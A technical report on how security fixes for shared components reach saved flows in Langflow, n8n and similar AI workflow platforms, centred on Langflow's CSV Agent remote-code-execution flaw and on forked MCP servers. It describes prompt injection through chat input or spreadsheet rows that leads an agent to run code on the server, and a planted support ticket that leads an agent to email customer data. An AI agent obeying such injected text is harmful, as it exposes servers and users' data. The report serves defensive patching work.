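# Patching shared components in user-built AI workflows

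## Flows, components and what a patch must reach

Langflow, n8n and Flowise are platforms on which people build AI applications by connecting ready-made components on a screen, often without writing code. The platform saves the resulting workflow, called a flow, as data and runs it on request. A component might be a model call, a file reader or an agent (a language model that chooses and uses tools to finish a task). Many flows share the same components, so a security flaw in one component is present in every flow that contains it. Getting a fix to all of those flows involves the people who write the component, the people who run the server and the people who own the flows, and these are often three different groups.

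Suppose a company wants its staff to ask questions about a spreadsheet in plain English. Someone builds a small flow in Langflow, an open-source tool, by dragging three components onto the canvas and connecting them in order. Chat Input receives the question. CSV Agent takes the question, a language model and the location of a CSV file (a table saved as plain text), and works out an answer. Chat Output displays the answer. Each use of a component in a flow is a component instance with its own settings, so one flow's CSV Agent might read sales figures while another's reads support tickets.

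According to Langflow's *Build flows*, when a message comes in, the platform turns the saved flow into a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. It sorts the steps so that each one follows the steps it depends on, then builds and runs them in turn, passing results along. Every component has Python code that the platform calls to build it. The platform therefore assembles the flow from saved data and component code at each run, rather than running a finished program.

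### How one component reaches many owners

Langflow users can start a flow from a blank canvas, from a template, by duplicating an existing flow or by importing one from a file. Every option except the blank canvas brings component instances with it. One of Langflow's own shared designs, *Conversational CSV Interface*, uses the chat input, CSV Agent and chat output pattern described above. It lists customer support, marketing, finance, human resources (HR) and product operations as possible uses.

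If all five departments in a firm take up the suggestion, the firm has five flows with five owners, none of whom wrote the CSV Agent. If HR then duplicates its flow for a second office, and Finance sends an exported copy of its flow to a subsidiary, which imports it on its own server, there are seven flows on two servers, and probably nobody has a list of them.

The component can also appear under another name. Langflow's *Components overview* explains that users can merge several components into a group and save the group to the component menu for reuse. Flows can call other flows, so an affected flow is any flow that contains the vulnerable component or depends on another flow that does.

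### The CSV Agent flaw

In February 2026, Langflow's maintainers disclosed that a flaw in the CSV Agent could let an attacker run arbitrary code on the server. The rest of this report uses that flaw, CVE-2026-27966, as its running example.

The cause is how the agent answers questions. To find which region sold the most, for example, the model can write a few lines of Python, which a tool then runs on the table. The tool is a Python REPL, an interpreter that executes whatever code it receives. Both the agent and the tool come from LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. LangChain's developers knew that the combination was risky, and in 2024 one of them, Yurtsev, put several such agents behind a setting named `allow_dangerous_code` (*Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*). The setting is off by default, and until a developer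 turns it on, the library raises an error instead of creating the agent. The accompanying notice warns developers against untrusted inputs and tells them to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm bad code can do.

LangChain had asked each developer to choose deliberately whether to turn the setting on, but Langflow's CSV Agent component turned it on for every user. OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to a single line in the component's source file, which fixes the value at "true". Users could not turn it off in the visual editor or the server's configuration. Langflow's *LangChain* lists the component's inputs as a model, a file path and an agent type. Nothing in those settings showed people building a flow that they were accepting the risk.

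Prompt injection was enough to exploit the flawed component. It means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Against most software, an attacker needs an error that lets data pass for code. This component turned text into running code by design. The model reads text and writes Python, which the component passes to a tool that runs it on the server. An attacker only has to influence what the model writes. The model might refuse, but refusals depend on wording and vary between models, and the component had no other check between the model's output and the interpreter.

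The official record, MITRE's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The rating is based on an attack over the network that needs no account and no help from a legitimate user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record that attackers could automate the attack and that a proof of concept existed.

In practice, the attacker needs a way to give the model text in a flow that contains the component. The obvious way is the chat box, which strangers can use if the owner has published the flow on a website. The spreadsheet is another possible route, because LangChain's table agent can include its rows in the model's prompt, and whoever supplied the file wrote those rows.

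What a stranger could do without logging in depended on the server's version and settings. According to Langflow's release notes, version 1.5 accepted requests without authentication by default. Version 1.6 required authentication for requests from other programs, but still logged in every visitor to the visual editor as a superuser. The official packages did not require sign-in by default until Langflow 1.13, released in October 2026. A "no privileges" rating therefore fit many default installations, though a server behind a company login would have been exposed mainly to the company's staff and anyone whose files they loaded.

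The code runs on the Langflow server, so the harm extends beyond the flow. The advisory warns of a full takeover of the server's environment. In the firm imagined above, six of the seven flows share one server. If five of them run fixed code but an attacker can reach the unpatched sixth, the attacker still gets the server and any data and passwords the five departments keep there.

### Four layers that can need a fix

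The spreadsheet flow uses four layers of software to answer each question. Any layer can contain a flaw, and different people can repair each one.

| Layer | In the CSV Agent case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The Langflow server, which stores and runs flows | Langflow's maintainers release a version; an administrator installs it |
| Libraries | LangChain, which supplies the agent and the Python tool | LangChain's developers release a version; an administrator installs it, usually along with the platform |
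| Component | The CSV Agent's source file | The component's author or Langflow's maintainers |
| Saved flow | The HR department's flow, with its CSV Agent instance and settings | The flow's owner |

Some flaws are only in the platform, so upgrading the server is enough to fix them. Langflow versions 1.6.0 to 1.6.3, for example, failed to read the file where many administrators keep their settings. If an administrator had disabled automatic login in that file, the bug could turn it back on and give every user superuser access. Version 1.6.4 fixed the bug, and no flows had to change.

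LangChain's 2024 `allow_dangerous_code` change made the library safer by default, but it didn't protect users of Langflow's CSV Agent because the component's code overrode that default. An administrator could have kept LangChain up to date and still had the flaw.

In early 2026, platform and component were hard to tell apart from outside because the CSV Agent's fix shipped in a Langflow release and one version number covered both. Langflow has since separated them further. In version 1.13, Langflow's *Bundle list* includes dozens of component sets, called bundles, that administrators install as separate packages or optional extras, and some of those packages have their own release schedules. Third-party contributors write many of the components in these bundles, according to Langflow's *About bundles*. An administrator can now infer less about a server's components from its version number.

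Users build their saved flows themselves, and no outside developer releases updates for them. A flow may need attention even when the three layers beneath it are sound, for instance because its owner has turned on a risky option.

### From advisory to redeployment

An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and gives the remedy. Langflow's maintainers published theirs on 25 February 2026. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a number in a shared catalogue that gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Other databases add their own labels, and OSV lists this flaw as *PYSEC-2026-376*.

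The notices disagree slightly on which versions are affected. *Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), a bulletin from CERT-Renater, the French research network's security team, reproduces the maintainers' advisory. The advisory lists versions below 1.6.9 as affected and 1.8.0 as patched, but doesn't cover the releases in between. MITRE's record lists everything below 1.8.0 as affected, and OSV's list includes 1.7.3 and the first three test builds of 1.8.0. The wider range is almost certainly right, because the fix first appears in Langflow's list of changes for the fourth test build. OSV has no record of which version introduced the flaw, so it counts every earlier release as affected, back to 0.0.31. All of these notices list affected versions of Langflow, and none has a field for affected flows.

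A patch is a change to code that removes a flaw. The advisory recommended leaving `allow_dangerous_code` off by default or deleting the setting. If users needed the feature, it recommended adding a visible switch that starts off. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that version 1.8.0 fixes the issue. The title of the change, "default remote code execution in CSV agent", suggests the maintainers changed the default and kept the feature.

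If so, a flow that receives the fixed component may stop answering questions until its owner intervenes, because LangChain will not create this kind of agent while the setting is off. An owner who turns the setting back on restores the original exposure, even with the new version of the component.

Version pins and redeployment affect whether a released patch reaches the flow that needs it. A version pin is a record that sets which version of a component or package a system uses. If an administrator pins Langflow to 1.7.3, the system keeps using that version, including its flaw, until someone edits the pin. A floating reference instead takes the newest available version each time the system resolves it. Redeployment means replacing the flow in service with an updated one. It matters because the flow that an owner edits and the flow that customers use may be separate copies, in which case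 correcting the owner's copy does not change the customers' copy.

Patch coverage measures progress as the share of affected flow deployments that run the fixed code. If each of the firm's seven flows is deployed once and two run the fixed CSV Agent, patch coverage is 2/7, or about 29%. To calculate this, somebody has to know how many flows there are and which code each one runs.

The Langflow release notes for 1.8 advise administrators to install the new version separately, import their flows and test them, "upgrading components as needed". In that wording, upgrading the server and upgrading the components in a flow are separate steps. The notes' highlights for 1.8 don't mention the CSV Agent, so an owner who read only the highlights would have no reason to think it needed upgrading.

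Suppose HR built its flow in January 2026, on an older server. In March the administrator installs version 1.8.0, which corrects the CSV Agent's source file on the server. Nobody has opened the HR flow in the meantime. When an employee types a question into it, does the flow run the CSV Agent code from 1.8.0 or the code from January?

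## How a saved flow gets its component code

With Langflow's default settings, the HR flow almost certainly still runs the code from January. Langflow saves a copy of each component's source code inside the flow, and a server upgrade does not change that copy. On n8n, a similar upgrade could have repaired the flow without anyone opening it, because n8n keeps component code on the server and saves only a name, a version number and settings in the flow.

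### Four ways to tie a flow to a component

Langflow copies a component's source code into the flow when a user adds the component. When the maintainers release a fix, they change the copy that future flows will receive. Existing flows keep using the old code until someone replaces it, unless an administrator sets the server to ignore the stored code. In the firm with seven CSV Agent flows, each flow has its own copy of the flawed line, and correcting the servers' source files doesn't change those copies.

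A version pin, whether in the flow or on the server, normally blocks a fix until someone changes the pin, because software publishers release fixes under new version numbers and leave old releases unchanged. Some platforms, including n8n, also let maintainers fix the code for an existing version number. A flow pinned to version 2 of a component then gets the corrected version 2 when the administrator upgrades the server.

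With a floating reference, nobody has to edit a version number. Squiz, whose integration software also builds flows from components, makes floating references the default. According to its *Fixing the version for a flow*, a new flow uses the "current version" of each component and moves to a newer one as soon as it comes out. The builder skips the step for choosing a version, so an owner who wants an older one has to go back and select it. Squiz offers that option for cases where the new version lacks a function the flow needs.

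*Update all components in flow* describes a button on elastic.io, another integration platform, that moves every step to the newest component version but does not set the steps to follow the "latest" alias, apparently a label that always points to the newest version. The flow gets the current fix but does not pick up later ones automatically. The button also creates a new draft of the flow, so someone presumably has to publish the draft before the fix takes effect.

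How quickly a floating reference delivers a fix depends on how often the system resolves it. Langflow's engine, LFX, can run exported flows without the full server, and administrators install it as a Python package. LFX's version numbers jumped from 0.5 to 1.10, and Langflow's *LFX and Langflow version compatibility* explains that a requirement of `lfx>=0.5`, with no upper limit, moves to the newest 1.x release at the next install, while `lfx<1.0` stays on 0.5. The package doesn't change between installs, so a server image built in January still contains the version installed then, however loose the requirement was.

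Langflow recommends a compromise, `lfx~=1.13.0`, which accepts 1.13.1 and 1.13.2 but not 1.14.0. If the maintainers publish a fix only in 1.14, a server with that requirement won't get it.

In the last arrangement, the flow calls a hosted service. The flow stores an address, a credential and the details of the request, and the provider runs the code on its own computers. Many flows reach their language model this way. When the provider fixes a flaw, every flow gets the fix with its next call, and the flow owners may never learn about the flaw. The same is true of a remote MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. If an administrator installs the MCP server locally instead, it is another package with its own pin or floating reference.

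A provider can also shut down the service. n8n's *Deprecated nodes* lists four components that n8n removed in version 2.0 because the outside services they connected to were no longer available. Flows that use those components fail. A provider can also repair only its own side of the connection, so if the flaw is in how the component prepares the request, such as sending a password where it shouldn't, the component itself needs the fix.

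One flow can combine several of these arrangements. HR's flow stores the CSV Agent's source code. That code uses whichever version of LangChain the administrator has installed, and it probably calls a model on someone else's computers. An administrator can't tell whether the flow has been patched without knowing which of those pieces had the flaw.

### From Langflow's sidebar to the saved flow

The CSV Agent starts as a Python file that Langflow's maintainers edit. Each release also includes an index of the built-in components, with their inputs and source code. In February 2026, two days after the advisory, the maintainers merged *fix: add ModelInput to listed components* (HimavarshaVS, 2026), which changed how the CSV Agent receives its language model. This change updated the Python file, the index and a history of code hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, so software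 can compare hashes to tell whether two copies of a component's code are identical.

The sidebar in the visual editor lists the components available on the server. When a user drags one onto the canvas, such as the CSV Agent, Langflow creates what its documentation calls a "detached copy", which later upgrades don't change. An older edition of the documentation compares the components in the sidebar to starter templates.

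Saving the flow also saves its copy of each component's code. If the owner exports the flow, Langflow writes a JSON file, a structured text file that describes each component instance, including its code, and the connections between instances.

This design makes sense because Langflow lets users open and edit the Python code of any component instance. HR could change how its CSV Agent handles dates without affecting the one in Finance. This requires separate code for each instance, which Langflow keeps even for the many instances that nobody edits.

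When the flow runs, Langflow compiles the stored code and executes it on the server. After the March upgrade, the server therefore has two versions of the CSV Agent. A new flow gets the fixed version from the sidebar, while the HR flow still runs the version saved in it.

*Components*, from the IBM company DataStax's own Langflow documentation, tells users that updating a component changes its code in place, and that they can confirm the update by comparing the Python before and after. This leaves little doubt that an outdated component in a saved flow keeps its old code, not just an old version label.

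Langflow shows update notices only in the editor. "Update ready" means that the new version should work in the flow as it is, and "Update available" means that it might break something. These labels indicate compatibility, not whether the update fixes a dangerous flaw or a spelling mistake. An owner whose flow answers questions through another program may have no reason to open the editor for months, and won't see either label until they do.

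### Fixes in the component and fixes in a library

Stored code is usually short because it leaves most of the work to other software on the server. For example, DataStax prints the full source of a component that splits long texts into pieces. Its opening lines import a text splitter from LangChain and a Langflow base class (shared code that several similar components build on). The rest mostly defines the settings and passes them along, and LangChain's package does the splitting.

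Suppose LangChain's developers find a flaw in the splitter and release a fix. An administrator installs the new package and restarts the server. Every flow with this component then uses the repaired splitter, including flows nobody has opened for a year. The text in the flow is unchanged, but its import now loads the new code. A fix in Langflow's base class would reach old flows in the same way.

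The CSV Agent also depends on an import. An automated reviewer's comments on HimavarshaVS's change quote the part of the component that creates the agent. The component imports LangChain's function for building CSV agents only when it needs it, and stops with an error if the administrator hasn't installed the package. The component's code therefore determines which options LangChain uses to build the agent.

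The flaw was in one of those options. An old copy of the component always passes `allow_dangerous_code=True`, so LangChain's safer 2024 default did not affect these flows.

A different change to LangChain would have helped. If its developers had sandboxed the Python tool, flows with old CSV Agent code would have used the sandbox after the next library upgrade. If they had removed the tool, those flows would have stopped working, which would at least have been safe.

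The reviewer's comments also show how Langflow repaired its component. By late February, the code read `allow_dangerous_code` from the instance's settings and treated a missing value as off, which kept the feature but made it optional. But the maintainers made this repair in the component's own source, which each flow copies.

Maintainers can keep a dangerous component out of new flows by deleting it, but deleting it, like correcting it, doesn't change flows that already contain its code. Langflow's maintainers removed a component called ALTK in version 1.13 and told users to replace it with the standard Agent. Users can no longer find ALTK in the sidebar, but a flow that already contains its code would presumably keep running it as long as the server has the libraries it imports.

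### Which copy Langflow runs

An administrator can change this behaviour with the setting `LANGFLOW_ALLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENTS`, described in Langflow's *Block custom components*. While the setting is on, which is the default, the server runs the code in each flow as its author left it. Langflow presents the setting mainly as a way to stop users from running their own Python on the server, but it also determines whether a component fix reaches existing flows.

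If the administrator sets it to false, Langflow uses the stored code of each component instance only to identify the component, then runs the server's copy. After an upgrade, a saved flow therefore gets the new component code the next time it runs. Langflow logs each substitution and doesn't alter the saved flow.

In this mode the editor still marks the component as outdated, even though the server is running the current code. A scan of the saved flows would flag the old CSV Agent, although the server's settings already prevent that code from running. With the default settings, a scan of the server would find the fixed CSV Agent and miss the old copies that are running. Calculating patch coverage on Langflow requires knowing both what the flow contains and which copy the server uses.

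The server doesn't run components it doesn't recognise, such as one that a user wrote in the editor. It also doesn't run a component if two installed components have the same type, because the flow's author could have meant either one. Administrators who want to keep a custom component can install it in a directory that the server reads at startup. The server then has its own copy, and later corrections to that copy also reach the flows that use it.

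Administrators who don't want Langflow to swap code in a working flow without anyone testing the result can also set `LANGFLOW_SUBSTITUTE_OUTDATED_COMPONENT_CODE` to false. Langflow then won't run any flow whose stored code differs from the server copy, and the error message lists the components that need updating. If an upgrade changes a popular component, every saved flow that uses it stops working until someone updates it, even if the change had nothing to do with security. This second setting has no effect while custom components are allowed.

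None of these choices was available at the HR flow's first upgrade. The CSV Agent fix came out in Langflow 1.8.0, and the release notes list the blocking setting among the changes in version 1.9. Substitution may be newer than that. The 1.9 edition of Langflow's *Block custom components* mentions the server's trusted code hashes but doesn't describe replacing outdated code, so the setting may originally have refused outdated code instead. Administrators on older releases therefore can't rely on the current documentation for how the setting works.

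#### Public flows

Langflow applies a stricter rule to flows that anyone can use without signing in. An owner can share a flow through a link called a Shareable Playground, and each visitor then runs the flow with the owner's permissions. For these runs, Langflow uses the server's copy of every component and refuses components it doesn't recognise, even if the administrator allows custom components elsewhere.

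One flow can therefore run two versions of a component on the same day. Suppose HR shares its flow through a public link and also uses it inside the company. A visitor who follows the link gets the server copy of the CSV Agent, while an employee who signs in and asks the same question gets the copy from January.

Many strangers reach a flow indirectly, though. A company might build its own web page, take customers' questions there and pass them to Langflow with an access key. Because the key is valid, Langflow treats those requests as authenticated and runs the stored code. The public rule depends on how a request arrives at the server, and the server cannot detect that the text came from someone outside the company.

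An administrator can also switch the public rule off with `LANGFLOW_ALLOW_PUBLIC_CUSTOM_COMPONENTS`, perhaps just to get one custom component working in a shared flow. But when custom components are allowed, the setting applies to every component in every public flow, so visitors would run whatever old code those flows contain, including any old copy of the CSV Agent. Installing the custom component on the server makes it work without this side effect.

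#### The change described for version 1.13.2

The next-release edition of Langflow's *Block custom components* describes a stricter default. From version 1.13.2, only superusers (accounts with full administrative rights) can write or edit component code unless the administrator decides otherwise. When a regular user runs a flow, its stored code must match the server's copy. If the stored code is out of date, Langflow rejects it instead of substituting the new code. This default applies to new servers and to existing ones once they are upgraded.

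Until now, upgrading Langflow alone left the old CSV Agent running. Under the new default, the upgrade would stop it for regular users, who would have to update the component before using the flow again. Administrators can restore the earlier behaviour by setting `LANGFLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENT_ADMIN_ONLY` to false.

The option existed before, but administrators had to turn it on, and it controlled who could write new code. Regular users could still run custom components already in their flows. IBM also found that Langflow did not enforce the option when a user ran a flow (*Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass*).

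It isn't clear whether the new default has shipped. Langflow's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, showed version 1.13.4 on 29 November 2026, which is past the release number given for the change. But the current documentation still described the restriction as optional on 24 November, and the highlights for 1.13 don't mention it. An administrator can find out by signing in with a regular account on a test server and running a flow with a harmless outdated component.

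Even if the change has shipped, it probably leaves some old flows unchanged. Under the documented rules, code that regular users run must have a match, but superusers can still write and run their own. On a server that still has automatic login, the new default would restrict nobody, so the old CSV Agent would presumably keep running.

### Flows that contain the old CSV Agent

The argument that the HR flow still runs the January code depends on three facts: the maintainers repaired the CSV Agent's own source, Langflow's flows keep a copy of that source that upgrades don't change, and Langflow runs the copy under its default settings. Langflow's documentation states the last two directly, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) supports the first by placing the fixed value in the CSV Agent itself.

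This conclusion is inferred from documentation and hasn't been tested. The administrator could easily test it without attacking anything, by importing an old flow into an up-to-date test server and checking whether the CSV Agent's code sets `allow_dangerous_code` to true. If it does and the server allows custom components, the documentation gives no obvious reason why the flow would be safe.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other settings. It assumes a server with the fixed CSV Agent and a flow from January that nobody has updated.

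| Server settings and user | Code that runs | Likely result for the old CSV Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Custom components allowed; signed-in user or access key | Stored code | The flow works and still has the flaw |
| Custom components allowed; visitor to a public link | Server copy | The old code doesn't run; the flow may fail |
| Stored code also allowed in public flows; visitor to a public link | Stored code | The flow works, and a stranger can reach the flaw |
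| Custom components blocked | Server copy | The old code doesn't run; the flow may fail |
| Custom components blocked and substitution off | None until someone updates the flow | The server refuses to run the flow |
| Default described for 1.13.2; regular user | None until someone updates the flow | The server refuses to run the flow |
| Default described for 1.13.2; superuser | Probably stored code | The flow works and still has the flaw |

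According to Langflow's documentation, flows keep running when the server substitutes its own code, but the CSV Agent may be an exception. HR's instance has no value for the dangerous-code setting, so the new code would treat the setting as off and LangChain would not create the agent. The model connection could also fail, because HimavarshaVS's change replaced the `llm` input with one named `model`, and the January flow still has its model connected to `llm`.

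Langflow might also refuse the component before that point. When an administrator blocks custom components, the server also stops running built-in components whose purpose is to execute code. The Python Interpreter is an example in the documentation, but it's unclear from the documentation whether the CSV Agent is also in this group. The maintainers seem to include it for public flows. IBM reported a flaw in Langflow's check on public flows, which failed to block the CSV Agent and several other agents that run code until version 1.10.2.

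So the settings that keep the old code from running may also stop the flow from answering questions. An HR manager whose spreadsheet assistant stops working after an upgrade might reasonably report a bug. The administrator would then have to explain that the assistant worked before because it could run any code on the company's server.

### Component versions in n8n

n8n would deliver a similar fix differently. When a user saves a flow, n8n records the version of each component in it (n8n calls components "nodes" and flows "workflows"). n8n's *Versioning* explains that a flow built with version 1 of a component continues to use version 1 after the developers publish version 2. New flows get the latest version.

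To a flow's owner, n8n looks much like Langflow, because the flow keeps behaving as it did when someone built it. But the n8n server holds the code for a component's old versions as well as its new one. If the maintainers find a flaw in version 1, they can correct it and ship the fix in the next n8n release. When the administrator upgrades the server, a flow that still specifies version 1 gets the corrected code without anyone having to find or open the flow.

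That only works if the maintainers fix every version that has the flaw, and there can be many. The AI Agent component was at version 3.1 in late 2026, with 15 earlier versions still available. The OpenAI component had 12 earlier versions, and HTTP Request, which fetches data from web addresses, had eight.

The work needed to fix a flaw depends on how the developers organised the component. In what n8n calls light versioning, a single file lists all the component's versions, and the code checks the version number where they differ. One correction is enough to fix a flaw in code that all versions share. With full versioning, developers put the versions in separate folders, such as `v1` and `v2`. If they copied a flaw from one folder to the next, someone has to check the old folders and correct each copy.

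A mistake in the code is easier to correct this way than a dangerous feature, because versioning keeps old behaviour available and the dangerous feature is part of that behaviour. Suppose the CSV Agent were an n8n component whose version 1 always let the model run Python. The maintainers could add a switch to version 2 that is off by default, but if they left version 1 alone, every flow saved with it would keep the flaw. If they also turned Python off in version 1, they would protect those flows but break them, despite having promised that existing flows would continue to work unchanged.

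n8n advises people to use the current version of a component in new flows to get the latest features and bug fixes. The advice suggests that older versions don't receive every fix. An administrator who reads that a new n8n release repairs the AI Agent therefore needs to know which of its 16 versions the maintainers repaired. A server can be fully up to date and still run a flawed version because a flow asks for it.

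n8n keeps deprecated components so that existing flows continue to run, but it will release no further updates or bug fixes for them. Its list of deprecated components has 42 entries, including Function, which runs JavaScript that users write, and an older tool for making web requests. If a researcher finds a flaw in one of these, under n8n's policy owners must replace the component, although the maintainers could make an exception for a serious flaw. Langflow also lets existing flows use what it calls legacy components, which it no longer supports.

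Flowise, ComfyUI and Dify also keep component code outside the flow. In Flowise's 2025 open-source releases, a saved flow stored the names of its components, and the server ran the code installed under those names. Flowise also saved a version number, but used it to warn owners about outdated components, not to select old code. ComfyUI, which is used mainly for generating images, looked up components by name in the same way. Users often add components to it from separate code repositories, so upgrading ComfyUI itself may leave a flawed add-on in place. Dify moved many of its tools and model connections into plugins in 2025, and a flow used the plugin version installed in its workspace.

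On these three platforms, an administrator who updates a component or plugin changes the code for every flow that uses it on that server or in that workspace. The fix therefore reaches more flows than it would on n8n, where old flows keep the old version, but it also carries more risk. If the new code expects an input that an old flow lacks, the flow may break as soon as the administrator installs the fix.

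The table below shows what a released fix changes under each arrangement. Version pins have two rows because a fix affects a pin to a published package differently from an n8n component version.

| Tie | Where the code is | What a released fix changes | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code, as in Langflow by default | In each flow's saved data | The copy that new flows receive; existing flows stay the same unless the fix is in something their code imports | Update every component instance, or set the server to run its own copy |
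| Version pin to a package, such as `lfx==1.13.0` | On the server, in the recorded version | Nothing | Edit the pin and reinstall |
| Version pin to a component version, as in n8n | On the server, alongside the other versions | Existing flows, if the maintainers correct the version they use | Upgrade the server; move the flow to a newer version if the maintainers didn't correct the old one |
| Floating reference, such as Squiz's "current version" or `lfx>=0.5` | On the platform or server, in the newest version at the last lookup | Every flow, once the system looks for a new version | Nothing if the platform looks by itself; otherwise reinstall |
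| Call to a hosted service | On the provider's computers | Every flow, at its next call | Nothing, unless the flaw is in the component that makes the call |

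## Forks, exported copies and flaws with no central fix

When Finance exported its spreadsheet flow for the subsidiary, the file included the old CSV Agent code. The parent company's administrator can repair every flow on its own server, but this doesn't change the subsidiary's copy. Someone at the subsidiary has to hear about the flaw, realise that it affects a flow from head office, and repair it there. If a colleague has saved the component as "Budget helper", a search for "CSV Agent" may not find it.

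When people download a flow template, the author's later corrections don't reach their copy. The same happens when developers fork a repository, which means copying a project's code and history to develop it separately. It also happens when people copy agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that skills usually come without a version history or any record of where their authors got them.

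### Why advisories miss forks

*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) explains how a known flaw can go unnoticed in a fork. OSV reads the history of the repository linked to an advisory and marks every commit (a saved set of changes) from the one that introduced the flaw up to the fix. A fork made in between starts with the flawed code. Its later commits have identifiers that exist only in the fork, so a tool that looks them up in OSV finds no known flaw.

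PANDA, a program-analysis tool, began as a fork of the emulator QEMU. Its developers worked separately for over a decade and rarely merged QEMU's changes. PANDA inherited a serious flaw that QEMU's developers later fixed, but the vulnerability report didn't mention PANDA.

To find more cases, Lefeuvre and colleagues traced known flaws from 7,162 open-source repositories through Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. They found 1.7 million forks whose latest code appeared to lack a fix. Only 1,364 of these had more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own, the researchers' threshold for real use. After further filtering, the team checked 195 combinations of a fork and a flaw by hand and found that 135 (69%) lacked the fix. The team received 13 replies from maintainers, nine of which confirmed a flaw. In most of the replies, maintainers said they lacked the resources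 to deal with it, so notifying them would not have been enough on its own.

### Anthropic's SQLite server

Anthropic, which created MCP, published example servers for developers to learn from. One of them let agents use SQLite, a database stored in a single file. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in that server. The server built database commands by pasting in text from requests, so text meant as data could become part of a command.

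In Trend Micro's example, an attacker uses a customer support ticket to plant instructions in the database. An agent later reads them as a trusted record and emails customer data to the attacker. The flaw therefore puts at risk both the database and anything the agent's other tools can reach.

Anthropic archived the repository on 29 May 2025, after people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times. When Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June, Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope", and it did not plan a patch.

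Anthropic had clearly labelled the server as a reference implementation not meant for production. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* calls the project's reference servers educational examples and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. A developer who forked the repository could have read the notice, but the people who used that developer's agent probably never saw it.

Excluding the code from vulnerability reporting also makes an official advisory less likely, and a scanner that relies on advisories can't detect a flaw without one. Some flaws in other MCP servers are missing from the main databases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports collecting 53 known flaws, 35 from NVD and 18 by reading through issue reports.

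The fork count doesn't show how many agents contain the flawed code, though Trend Micro concludes from it that thousands do, many of them probably in production. A GitHub fork copies a whole repository, and the SQLite server appears to have shared one with Anthropic's other examples, so many of the people who forked it may have wanted a different server. Others fork a project to suggest a change and never run their copy. But the count leaves out anyone who installed the server as a package or pasted its code into a private project. The number of copies in use could be far below 5,000 or above it.

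Each owner has to repair their own copy. Trend Micro tells developers to check whether they forked the server before 29 May 2025 or use an archived version. If so, they should rewrite every database call to pass data separately from the command.

### A fixed fork and a flawed original

Anthropic's Postgres server had a similar flaw, but this one was fixed in a fork and not in the original package. The server was supposed to give agents read-only access to a Postgres database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows that a request could get around this restriction and change or delete data.

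An outside researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog's engineer found it independently and reported it on 1 April 2025, with a patch. On 9 April the engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, a software company with its own public fork, and Zed released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic fixed the code in its repository on 29 May and archived the server that day, but did not release a fixed package. The version on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and the ready-made image on Docker Hub still had the flaw.

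Zed's fixed package is version 0.1.4 and Anthropic's flawed one is 0.6.2, so an administrator who assumes that the higher number is newer and safer would choose the flawed package. A floating reference to Anthropic's package wouldn't help, because 0.6.2 was the newest release under that name. Someone who checked Anthropic's repository would see the corrected code and might wrongly assume that the package contained it.

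In August 2025, Datadog found that the npm package still had about 21,000 downloads a week and the Docker image had 1,000. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* gives later npm figures of 100,059 downloads in November 2025 and 312,391 in a single month about five months later. These figures count downloads rather than users, and one automated system that reinstalls the package every hour adds about 720 downloads a month. Still, archiving the server and marking the package as deprecated did not stop people and programs from installing it.

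### How common copying is

Researchers have started to measure copying among MCP servers and agent skills, though nobody seems to have published a similar count for flow templates. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, collected 7,508 MCP server repositories and compared them in pairs, leaving out pairs by the same developer. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words and symbols that two repositories share, divided by the number that appear in either:

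J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two repositories each contain 100 distinct words and symbols and share 90 of them, they have 110 distinct ones in total, so the score is 90/110, or about 82%. The other measure, ssdeep, matches long stretches of code, so it can detect a copied block even if someone has edited the code around it.

About 6% of repositories (441) scored at least 80% on the Jaccard measure when compared with some other developer's repository, and 391 did on ssdeep. High scores can also come from standard setup code, so the researchers read 20 high-scoring pairs for each measure. They judged 12 of the Jaccard pairs (60%) and 17 of the ssdeep pairs (85%) to be real copies. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be 15 or 20 points lower.

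The 80% cutoff probably misses most of the copying, so Kim and colleagues may be right to call it "pervasive", though the word seems strong for 6% of repositories. The researchers read 20 of the 107,481 pairs with Jaccard scores between 40% and 60%, and five were copies. If that rate held throughout, the group would contain about 27,000 copied pairs, compared with about 450 above the cutoff.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) seems to contradict this. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 on npm, got 195 of them to run, and compared the names and descriptions of their tools. No tool closely matched a tool on another server.

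Both results could be right. Afsar compared descriptions, while Kim and colleagues compared code. Afsar acknowledges that people may copy a server's code and rewrite its descriptions, and only a code comparison would find those copies. Afsar also sampled only about one in 18 of the eligible servers, so if a server had a single copy on the list, the chance of drawing both was about one in 330.

Afsar's sample also shows why a count of published copies exaggerates the number in use. Of the 400 servers, 150 failed to start on a single attempt for reasons other than missing credentials.

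#### Copies of agent skills

Copying appears to be much more common among skills. Zhu and colleagues analysed 137,470 skills from a public registry with a program that compares their metadata, written instructions and code separately. The program matched 66.8% of the skills with at least one other skill, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors.

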